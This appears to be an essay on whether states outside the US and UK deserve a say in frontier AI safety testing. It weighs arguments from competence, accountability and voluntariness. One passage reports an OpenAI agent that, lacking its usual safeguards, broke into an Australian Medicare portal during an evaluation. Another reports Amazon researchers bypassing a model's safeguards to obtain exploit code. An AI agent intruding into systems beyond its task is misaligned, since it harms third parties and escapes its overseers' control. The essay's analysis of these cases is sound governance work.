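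People also gain this kind of knowledge from experience of disasters. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost around 2.4% of a year's GDP. The officials who dealt with it presumably know which services failed first and how long people could manage without them. Ireri and colleagues propose consulting African experts about likely damage, and it would make just as much sense to consult experts in Costa Rica.

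The scale of this work also makes it hard to do in only two capitals. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the meeting that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50 of them. Abhishek Singh of India's government AI programme said that developers and researchers mostly evaluate models in English, although India alone has 22 official languages. In the joint exercises, human speakers had to correct automatic judges that scored too leniently, so an institute without such speakers cannot do part of its job competently, however good its engineers are.

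A defender's obvious answer is to hire them. London could employ a Malawian midwife without giving Malawi's government any say. That would be better than the present neglect and cheaper than founding a new institute. But the midwife can contribute much less if the existing institute has already decided to test only for weapons.

Local knowledge doesn't confer authority either. Expertise in childbirth no more puts the midwife in charge than expertise in hacking does the British institute, and a government doesn't share her competence just because she lives under it. The argument from local knowledge therefore supports asking whoever has the knowledge, whether or not they work for the state.

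### Whether exclusion causes incapacity

Critics can also reply that the competence argument partly reverses cause and effect. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a cycle of dependency and exclusion. Countries with computing, data and researchers also shape the standards, while companies there pay salaries that draw talented people away from other countries. Those countries then have even less to contribute to the next discussion of the rules.

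The British institute's history gives this claim some support. Britain hired people from the leading companies, and its work with such companies now gives it what the institute calls "privileged access" to their development approaches. Its staff have learned a good deal about testing unreleased models by doing it. South Korea's larger role after its first joint exercises also suggests that institutes improve with practice.

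Refusing someone swimming lessons because she can't swim would be unfair. Similarly, if the existing testers keep other governments out of testing and then cite those governments' inexperience as the reason, they are relying on a fact they helped to create.

However, exclusion from testing explains only part of the gap. Okolo and Raji emphasise other causes, including poor schools, a shortage of specialised teachers and weak internet connections. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. These problems are much older than frontier testing, and an invitation to London would not fix them. A new institute can also practise on powerful models that anyone can download, as the Network's members did in their joint exercises. But that practice doesn't teach it how to examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off and persuade the developer to repair it.

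The causal claim also doesn't establish that an excluded government is ready to test now. A woman who was unfairly denied swimming lessons should get them, but she shouldn't work as a lifeguard until she can swim well.

### Delay and false assurance

Defenders have a good point that the ability to test models takes a long time to build. Nineteen months passed between the founding of the British taskforce and the joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, even though Britain began with more money and better access to experts than almost any other country could offer. Hiring is slow even in the United States. In its request, NIST assumes that 34 new posts will yield only 25 years of full-time work in their first year, because some will stand empty. Developers release new models every few months, so a country that starts training testers today will have no effect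 on the next several releases.

This is a good argument against waiting for every country to build an institute before involving any of them, but it gives countries little reason to delay building one. Models change quickly, but many testing skills carry over from one model to the next, and a country that puts off training its people will be no nearer to having testers in five years. In the meantime, an experienced institute could test models on questions that other countries propose.

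The more serious worry is that an inexperienced tester will declare a dangerous model safe. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poor country's institute would be under constant pressure to run cheap tests.

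An example with invented figures shows how much harm this could do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the ability is there, an experienced institute would find it 90% of the time and an inexperienced one 40% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm. If the experienced institute finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If the inexperienced institute finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or about 13%. A minister who trusts the inexperienced institute's result as much as the experienced one's will accept more than five times as much risk as she thinks.

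But suppose both institutes test the model and neither finds anything. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1.5%, slightly lower than if only the experienced institute had tested it. The improvement would be smaller if both tended to miss the same things, and larger if the inexperienced institute's staff spoke a language that the other's didn't. A weak test can do harm if it replaces a strong one or is mistaken for one, but adding it to a strong one doesn't weaken the evidence, provided that the institute is honest about how little the test can show.

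Real testers raise false alarms, which could delay useful models, and every additional tester takes up the developer's time. Wider access may also leak dangerous capabilities, but that is a separate argument about security, and it would apply to skilled testers too.

Experienced institutes can give false assurance too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods might check only whether an agent booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Everyone is to some extent a beginner at this kind of testing, which weakens the case for trusting a single institute's clean result but doesn't mean that all institutes are equally competent.

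### Building capability

Several proposals start from the premise that poor countries can't each build an institute like Britain's, but offer ways to test models outside the countries that do it now. One is to pool scarce expertise across a region, as Orembo and Segun's group want Africa to do. If ten economies the size of Kenya's each contributed the share of GDP that Britain spends on its institute, they would raise about $32 million a year. That is nearly three times the American centre's current base funding, but well short of the British institute's budget.

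Research groups in several countries began a looser version at the Indian summit in February 2026, when they launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab is one of the founders, said that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon and that members would pool their abilities instead. The network's first projects cover multilingual benchmarks, harms to women, evaluation methods, health tools and rules for government purchasing. None of these clearly requires an unreleased model. The purchasing rules could have the most direct effect, because a health ministry that won't buy an untested tool gives the supplier a reason to have it tested.

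The new network has weaknesses too. Its founders are research organisations, so they can't order a hospital to stop using a faulty model. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, which hosts another founding partner, observed that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time and urged them to coordinate. If they compete for the same few specialists, pooling could spread the expertise even more thinly.

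Wiaterek and colleagues prefer the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes safety standards in its programmes for helping countries adopt nuclear technology. They contrast this with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, and which they treat as an example of ignoring local risks. Under the agency's approach, a country that adopted AI in its clinics would also receive training in how to test it. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an inspector's training stays useful for longer than an AI tester's would.

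Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, accept more of the competence argument than these other writers. They say the anchor of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". Adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy, they argue, but real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and use computing power. They warn against "Southern romanticism", which means emphasising a right to be heard while overlooking how much Southern countries differ in ability and interests. India and Brazil can try to shape rules, for example, while many Pacific and Caribbean states mostly rely on templates from international bodies.

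Cai and Guan would therefore create an international fund for building capacity, let regions recognise each other's testing tools, and have weaker countries take on duties in stages. They would also add clauses to agreements with foreign suppliers to keep countries from being locked in to one supplier. These sensible measures would do more for a clinic in Lusaka than another seat at a summit would. The measures would also suit any power with models and equipment to offer, and Cai and Guan present China's open-source models and Digital Silk Road as an alternative for developing countries.

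But capability doesn't guarantee a say, as the British institute's loss of access in September showed. Seats and capability are both worth having, and each is more useful with the other. People also shouldn't have to wait for capability before anyone listens to them. A country that will need ten years to train its testers has patients using AI tools now, and they can report a wrong dose without knowing how the model works.

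### What inexperienced governments can still ask for

The competence argument does show that a government has no claim to test frontier models alone, or in place of a better institute, until it can test them well. In the meantime, it can reasonably ask to have its people work alongside experienced testers on tasks they can handle.

The argument is also a good reason not to settle technical questions by vote. Whether a simulated network is realistic or an automatic judge is reliable doesn't depend on how many governments think so. But no laboratory has special authority over which risks are acceptable, so the argument can't rule out a vote or a veto on that question. It doesn't support one either, and a government that used a vote or veto without understanding the test results could do a lot of damage.

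The argument from competence does little to weaken the case for weaker forms of a say. To receive results, a state needs someone who can read a report and warn the banks. To be consulted, it needs to know its own hospitals, languages and criminals, and excluded states often have this knowledge when the testers lack it. A state can propose questions without a laboratory, and the testers can reject bad questions if they give a reason.

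## The argument from accountability

Expert testers can still be careless or neglect dangers to people they don't need to please, so defenders of the present arrangement also have to explain what holds the testers accountable. They point out that the American and British institutes work for governments that can question them, cut their budgets and dismiss their directors, and that voters can remove those governments. They argue that if dozens of other governments joined in, nobody would know whom to blame for a missed danger, and some of those governments would answer to no one.

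### What it takes to hold someone to account

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may then face consequences, from a fine to humiliating publicity. If no consequence is possible, the first party is only supplying information. Under this definition, an institute that publishes a report and takes no questions is transparent but not accountable.

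Accountability also comes after the fact. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, illustrate this with two powers in the American constitution. A president's veto is a check because it can stop a bill from becoming law, whereas impeachment is a form of accountability because it punishes past conduct. Consultation comes before a decision, so Bovens treats it as separate from accountability. A testing institute could therefore be fully accountable without consulting the people its choices affect. Still, people who expect to have to explain their decisions later usually take more care in making them.

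### Answering to voters or to the people affected

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who may demand an explanation from people with power. In the delegation model, they answer to those who gave them the power, and they abuse it if they go beyond what they were given or use it for the wrong purpose. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect.

The two models of accountability can conflict, as they do at the World Bank. Governments created and fund the bank, and the largest financial powers control its board. According to Grant and Keohane, senior officials who badly antagonised the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. They consider this entirely proper under the delegation model. But the bank also speaks of empowering poor people, and it might behave very differently if it answered to them instead of the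 US Treasury.

The conflict between delegation and participation is usually hard to see within a democracy, because the voters who give a government its power also live under its decisions. A British voter helps choose the government that runs the testing institute and lives with the models it tests, while a Malawian lives with the models but has no vote for that government. Defenders of the institutes judge accountability by delegation and critics judge it by participation, so both can be sincere when they disagree about whether an institute is accountable.

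Grant and Keohane don't think either model is enough by itself. The participation model, like the all-affected principle, can include far too many people. For example, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' group. But states and companies hold a great deal of power over outsiders who never delegated it to them. Under a pure delegation model, Malawians would have no complaint against the British institute, because they never authorised it to decide which dangers to look for and so can't accuse it of betraying their trust.

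### Blame in a shared programme

The worry about blurred blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands, is serious. A policy may pass through several committees whose members leave before anyone notices it has failed, so outsiders struggle to work out who was responsible. If ten governments chose the tests, three ran them and two others scored the answers, each could blame the rest for a missed danger.

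Grant and Keohane give another reason for keeping testers and judges apart. People who keep some distance from those they appoint can judge what the appointees do without being implicated in it. A government that had voted to skip a test would find it awkward to condemn the testers for skipping it. Some excluded states might therefore do better as critics of a testing programme than as partners in it.

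The argument from accountability counts against giving many governments a vote or a part in running the tests. It hardly counts against letting them read the results and question the testers, since that adds observers without adding decision-makers. Too many observers also cause problems, because each may apply a different standard, and an institute that had to answer 190 governments separately would have little time left for testing. Governments could reduce this burden by submitting joint questions through regional groups.

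A joint programme could also avoid much of the confusion by making one institute responsible for each test and recording who chose its scope. Bovens notes that courts often deal with the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation responsible, without first working out which official did what.

The present arrangement doesn't make it very clear who is to blame either. When a tested model causes harm, the institute can say that it never certified the model as safe, and the developer can say that a government had examined it. Informal cooperation between officials of different countries makes blame even harder to assign. Grant and Keohane find that such networks are very weakly accountable, partly because it is often unclear who gave them their powers. Members with similar interests may also collude against outsiders, which is harder when the membership is more varied.

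A government's lack of accountability is a good reason to limit what it may decide, but not to refuse it an explanation. Many unaccountable governments are also under more outside control than the argument assumes. A poor state that depends on foreign aid often has to account for its policies to the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Grant and Keohane conclude that powerful democracies such as the United States answer to their own citizens but much less reliably to anyone abroad.

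### A missed danger that harms only foreigners

Suppose the British institute tests whether a new model can attack electricity grids. The tests use control systems common in Europe and leave out an older kind that only three African countries still have. After the release, criminals use the model to shut down one of those countries' grids for nine days, and forty hospital patients die there, though nobody in Britain loses power.

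Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Applied to this case, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who could use it against the institute | What the injured state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials and ministers | Ask a minister to act |
| Supervisory | Parliament | Ask a member of Parliament to raise the matter |
| Fiscal | The Treasury and Parliament | Nothing, since it pays nothing |
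| Legal | Courts | Sue, if it could find a law the institute had broken |
| Market | Nobody directly, since the institute sells nothing | Stop buying the model, which would punish the developer |
| Peer | Other testing institutes | Persuade one of them to complain |
| Reputational | Journalists, researchers and other governments | Publicise the failure |

British ministers and members of Parliament hold most of these powers, and no British voter has been hurt. Whether they would act depends on why the institute missed the flaw. If a tester had misread the results, ministers would have reason to worry, because the same carelessness could endanger British hospitals next time. British oversight therefore gives foreigners some protection against incompetence.

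But if the institute left out the older systems because Britain doesn't use them, it did what ministers wanted. They would have no reason to punish it, and might have objected if it had spent a month on equipment found only in Africa. Making the institute more accountable to Britain wouldn't help the three countries, because the testers would already be fully meeting Britain's standard, which doesn't cover the systems those countries use. Grant and Keohane warn more generally that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its own citizens can work against the interests of foreigners.

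That leaves the injured state with public criticism. This can work even when nobody has broken a law, as it did in the 1990s when activists criticised Nike over the conditions in its suppliers' factories. An institute that wants other countries to respect its science also has a reputation to protect. But Grant and Keohane think that a powerful government can largely ignore criticism from abroad if its own public isn't troubled by it. The injured state would also need to know that the institute had tested some control systems and not others.

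### What the institutes promise and publish

The American centre openly represents US interests. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026), the US government wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. It said American participation was meant to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

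This is not scandalous under the delegation model, since Americans pay for the centre and would have a grievance if it promoted someone else's interests. The same statement also commits the centre to "gold-standard measurement science", and the two aims are more likely to conflict over which tests to run than over how to run them.

The British institute focuses on security, but it is unclear whose. It publishes more than the American centre, which had stopped releasing its research by November, and its report on Mythos Preview was fairly detailed. But in January even Parliament couldn't find out which companies had given the institute their latest models.

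Some of this secrecy is sensible, because it keeps unfixed flaws and developers' trade secrets from becoming public. But it also weakens the one form of accountability that foreigners can use. An outsider can criticise a test the British institute has published, but can't tell how many tests it has withheld or which dangers it considered and dropped.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 showed what a government can do when another party's testing goes wrong on its territory. On 18 June, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked one of its agents to research spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer,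 and retrieved non-public data there.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that its agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But the incident shows that testing a model can endanger people abroad before anyone decides whether to release it.

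The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September the company emailed an Australian government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Of those 92 days, the breach went unrecorded for up to 54, OpenAI kept it to itself for at least 29, and the Australian government took 9 to pass the news on. Australia belongs to the Network, but membership did not get its institute an earlier warning.

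On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify victims even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

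Most of the elements of accountability were present: an explanation, questions from a committee, and a judgement from its chair, who called the incident "utterly unacceptable". There were also mild consequences. OpenAI suffered bad publicity and changed its procedures, and Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Australia had a good deal of leverage. It can write laws for a rich market, and AI companies want it to relax its copyright rules so they can train models on books and music. Its signals intelligence agency could contact OpenAI and help investigate. But the government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, which gives it a reason not to be too harsh.

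A poorer state would probably have received an email too. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. But its chief strategy officer seems unlikely to have flown to Lilongwe to apologise to Malawi's parliament. Malawi would also have found it harder to check OpenAI's account. Australian staff searched their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than the company admitted. Even with a round-the-clock security centre, they took five days to confirm the vulnerability. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A country with fewer security staff would depend even more on the company's honesty.

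The affair was about a company's conduct in its own evaluation, so it is only indirect evidence about government institutes. But it does show that a state can hold a tester to account without helping to run the tests, and that this works best for states that have something the tester wants.

### A briefing for finance ministries

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) tried to get information before any harm had occurred. It is an advisory body of finance officials, central bankers and regulators from the G20 countries, chaired by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. In April 2026 it began collecting what its members knew about Mythos, because financial systems outside the United States had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said in Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos* that the FSB would share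 the information so that everybody could work from the right facts.

In May, Anthropic agreed to Bailey's request to brief FSB members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times. The Irish Times carried the story as *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, according to CNA's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, and it is unclear whether the briefing took place.

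Bailey couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. His leverage came from his position, since FSB members supervise many of the world's largest banks, and an AI company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. But Anthropic had by then agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute Mythos more widely, so a briefing may have been the most it could offer.

A briefing like this isn't accountability by Bovens's definition, because Anthropic didn't have to give it and could decide what to leave out, and the FSB couldn't impose a penalty. The briefing could still help finance ministries get flaws in their banks' software repaired.

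The FSB's members include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but most poor countries are outside it. IMF officials warned in the same month that emerging and developing countries may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers look for weak defences. Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He was especially worried about the few suppliers on which many financial firms depend (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). A bank in Lusaka can rely on the same supplier as a bank in London but hear about its flaws much later.

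The FSB could address this without adding seats. It already has Regional Consultative Groups, which bring in authorities from countries outside its membership. The FSB (2026) has also appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how those groups can contribute more. If the groups also passed on warnings about AI, Zambia's central bank could learn of a danger at about the same time as the Bank of England.

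### A duty to notify or publish

The main weakness of these arrangements is that they depend on goodwill, so an obvious remedy is a duty to tell people. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents.

Such a duty would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 48 hours of recording the breach, the warning would have come about 27 days earlier, less than a third of the 92 days. The longest delay arose because nobody had noticed the breach. A useful duty would therefore require companies to monitor their tests and report what they find. That can be costly, and OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents. But Kwon also said that the company now monitors its training runs as they happen, which should make later searches smaller.

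A duty to notify also leaves open who should be notified. The security chief of the agency that runs Medicare wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since his staff were still securing the system. But a government can also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, so any confidential warning should have a date after which the public is told too.

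Notification can't help with a danger that nobody has looked for. In the electricity grid example, the British institute had no warning to give because it hadn't tested the older control systems. The institute would also need a duty to publish the broad scope of its tests, including what it chose to leave out and why. The three African countries could then ask it to reconsider, or find someone else to run the test. Grant and Keohane suggest borrowing administrative law's practice of "notice and comment", in which an agency announces its plans and takes comments before it decides. An institute could do this once a year while keeping control of its programme.

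A list of untested systems might interest attackers too, so the institute would have to describe some gaps in general terms or share them only in confidence. Publicity can also make people timid. Grant and Keohane expected that fierce criticism of the World Bank's big dams would lead it to avoid building even the beneficial ones. Similarly, an institute that had to defend every omission might choose tests because they looked good, even if they were less likely to find problems. Developers could also stop sharing models if they disliked what the institute published, since the testing agreements are voluntary.

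Publishing reasons would still not be enough for accountability if nobody could do anything about a bad one. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, emphasise that to challenge AI companies' decisions, the public needs the ability to organise, a separation of powers and access to independent information. These conditions apply fairly well to testing institutes too. Small states could complain jointly, someone outside the institute could judge their complaints, and independent researchers could check the institute's claims. An ombudsman who accepted complaints from abroad might be an adequate judge. Bovens observes that ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone but can be very effective at getting mistakes corrected.

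Under these duties, an excluded state would get earlier warnings, an explanation of what the testers had chosen to ignore, and somewhere to complain. It would still have no control over which tests were chosen, and a government that thought the testers' priorities unjust might reasonably remain dissatisfied. But it would have a written record of its requests and the reasons they were refused. If the institute kept refusing sensible requests for bad reasons, that record would be the best evidence for giving outsiders a vote.

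## Voluntary company arrangements and state power

A testing institute that refuses another country's request can say that it never owed that country anything. On this view, the institute tests models only because companies let it, and an arrangement between a company and a government is nobody else's business. This defence depends on the claim that the testers don't rule anybody abroad, not on whether they are skilled or answer to anyone.

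### The argument that nobody is being ruled

The full argument is as follows:

1. An institution has to justify its power to people only if it rules them, by giving them binding orders or forcing them to comply.
2. A company that lets an agency test its unreleased product doesn't rule any third state.
3. The agency that runs the test doesn't rule any third state either.
4. Excluded states can still regulate the product, refuse it, or require their own tests before anyone sells it at home.
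5. So neither the company nor the agency owes an excluded state a seat.

Suppose a Danish company shows its early trial data on a new drug only to the Danish regulator. Peru's regulator may be annoyed, but nobody would say that Denmark was governing Peru, because Peru's regulator can refuse to approve the drug or demand the same data before Peruvian pharmacies sell it.

The argument rests on a sensible view of legitimacy. A government's legitimacy comes into question because it issues orders and punishes those who disobey. An adviser whom everyone can ignore doesn't face that question, although she may still be careless. The American and British institutes are more like the adviser, since they generally can't order a developer to change a model, much less order Zambia to buy it.

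The developer also has a claim. If every affected state had a right to examine an unreleased model, a company would have to open its most valuable and dangerous property to as many as 193 governments. A company that had voluntarily agreed to one test might cancel it to avoid the others.

In the literature on AI, Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) comes closest to this argument. He opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, and his first objection is that these calls don't answer any demand for legitimation. He also thinks that wider participation would duplicate existing governance structures, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral problems of its own, and be the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

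Some of these objections apply well to testing. Kenya already has a parliament and regulators that can deal with AI in Kenya. If a ministry has six engineers and sends two of them to meetings in London, it has four left to check hospital software at home.

But Himmelreich supports this view only in part. He objects to broad public participation, and concludes that AI should become more democratic through better administrative and executive decision-making. A testing institute is an executive body, so a foreign government's wish to question one is closer to what he recommends than to what he criticizes. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, are less sympathetic to such scepticism. They identify eight common arguments against democratizing AI that they regard as plausible misconceptions, though they accept that democratization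 may have drawbacks.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Being ruled is one reason to be owed a say, but under the all-affected principle, being affected by a decision is another. The argument from voluntariness can therefore count against giving excluded states a vote, but it hardly weakens their claim to be heard.

### From a private test to an export ban

Whether a testing arrangement involves ruling anyone abroad depends on how much power the government has in it. Suppose a company first hires a private tester, then invites one government to test its models. Later that government gains the power to delay a release, and finally the power to cut off foreigners' access to the models.

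A company that hires a private tester decides what to do with the report and can end the contract. Patients abroad may have a complaint if the tester is careless, but nobody has used public power over them.

When a company invites a government to test its model, the work involves officials and tax money, so that government's own citizens can demand an account of it. The invitation doesn't change the legal position of other countries. The argument from voluntariness still holds, provided the company could have refused without suffering for it.

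That condition is harder to establish in Washington than it sounds. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign nationals use* that the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. Anthropic sued and won at least one early ruling. The dispute wasn't about testing, but a company negotiating a testing agreement with the same government has reason to take it into account.

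If the government can delay a release, the company needs its permission, so the government is exercising public power over the company. A delay makes hospitals in Ohio and Malawi wait for the model, but only people in Ohio can vote against the officials responsible. However, nobody has ordered the Malawian hospital to do anything.

The US government came close to this in 2026 through requests to companies, without a formal power of delay. According to Gold, it used an executive order in June to ask companies to share models with advanced hacking abilities with the government up to 30 days before other partners got them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

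A power to cut off foreigners goes further, because it applies by nationality and exempts the home country's citizens. The United States used that power on 12 June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released two versions of a new model three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's scheme for defending software.

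Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

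The Commerce Department had issued the order under export law. Gold cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. But if it was right, the order removed Fable 5 from the world market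 for something that rival products could also do.

The American government and the British institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Neither test prompted the order, which supports the claim that a testing agency doesn't by itself rule anyone.

Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, the older model from April. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco. It also reports that ENISA, the European Union agency that helps the 27 member countries defend their systems against cyberattacks, was cut off. Constantin points out that who kept access depended on the export rule rather than on merit.

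The government began to relent on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model (letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

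The model returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the American government. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model. A programmer in Nairobi whose harmless request gets blocked is therefore using a product that the American government helped to shape.

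### How far access to Mythos 5 returned

Sources disagree about who regained access to Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) says the decision restored global access to both models. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, says access returned "for everyone at once". But on 30 June Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and that it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. A short update on 1 July says access to both models "is now restored" but does not specify for whom.

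These accounts probably describe different things. The licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June, but Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and some foreign partners seem to have waited longer for it. If so, Anthropic kept seeking the government's agreement after the law had stopped requiring a licence, and a voluntary arrangement partly replaced the order.

Reports that Washington controlled foreign access before June are partly right. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to distribute Mythos more widely, but Glasswing expanded abroad on 2 June, so the request wasn't a lasting ban. Gold's source says that officials preparing the June executive order discussed barring foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never reached a draft. In 2025, the Biden administration also wrote a rule to limit where companies could deploy frontier models,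 but the government rescinded it before it took effect. So Washington had influenced foreign access by asking, but the order of 12 June seems to have been its first legal command about a particular model.

### Where public power begins

Public power begins when a government can decide what a company may do, whether or not the company agrees. In law, this happens when the government gains the power to delay a release, but in practice it can begin earlier, because companies take a request more seriously when it comes from someone who could issue an order.

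The events of June also show how a voluntary test can become part of a system of permission. Anthropic says that the American testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick then announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The centre still couldn't stop a release itself, but its findings were available to the people who could.

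On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to help official testers, and supply computing power for their research. It had worked with American testers for nearly two years and may well have wanted to do all this anyway, but the timing makes it harder to show that the commitments were voluntary.

A defender can reply that the order bound only Anthropic, an American company. Foreign users lost a supplier, which is common, and no country has a general right to another country's products. This fairly describes ENISA's situation, since the order didn't require the agency's officials to do anything.

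The claim that the United States rules nobody abroad is less accurate for re-export controls, which also cover passing a product from one foreign country to another. For example, it would be false if the United States applied a re-export ban to a firm in Kenya that built Fable 5 into an accounting tool for a client in Tanzania.

Under the all-subjected principle, the Kenyan firm could ask for a say in the export rule but not in the choice of tests. But the two become hard to separate if a product has to pass a test before foreigners can use it. If Kenya's access depended on the American centre judging a model's safeguards good enough, the centre's standard would work like a rule for Kenyans, and they could object to it even if they had no complaint about the quality of the testing.

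Companies may also exercise governing power without help from a state. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) notes that private companies are often the main enforcers of copyright law, and that they govern much of digital life because states have left a gap. The paper argues that anyone who uses AI systems to govern must meet standards of legitimacy, and that the people on whose behalf they govern are entitled to the information needed to judge whether they do. This counts against treating a company's choices as purely private, since Anthropic decides which requests its models will refuse from people in many countries. The argument gives foreigners less support in the case of the June order, because the American government was acting on behalf of Americans.

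### Domination without commands

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that power can need justifying even when no one gives an order. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if he is able to interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do what he likes for years, but only because the master allows it, and that could change with the master's mood. In later work Pettit extended the idea to states, arguing that other states and powerful companies can dominate them.

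On 11 June nobody had yet interfered with foreign users of Fable 5, but one government could take the model away at any time without having to consider them. If Pettit is right, that gave them grounds for complaint even before the order.

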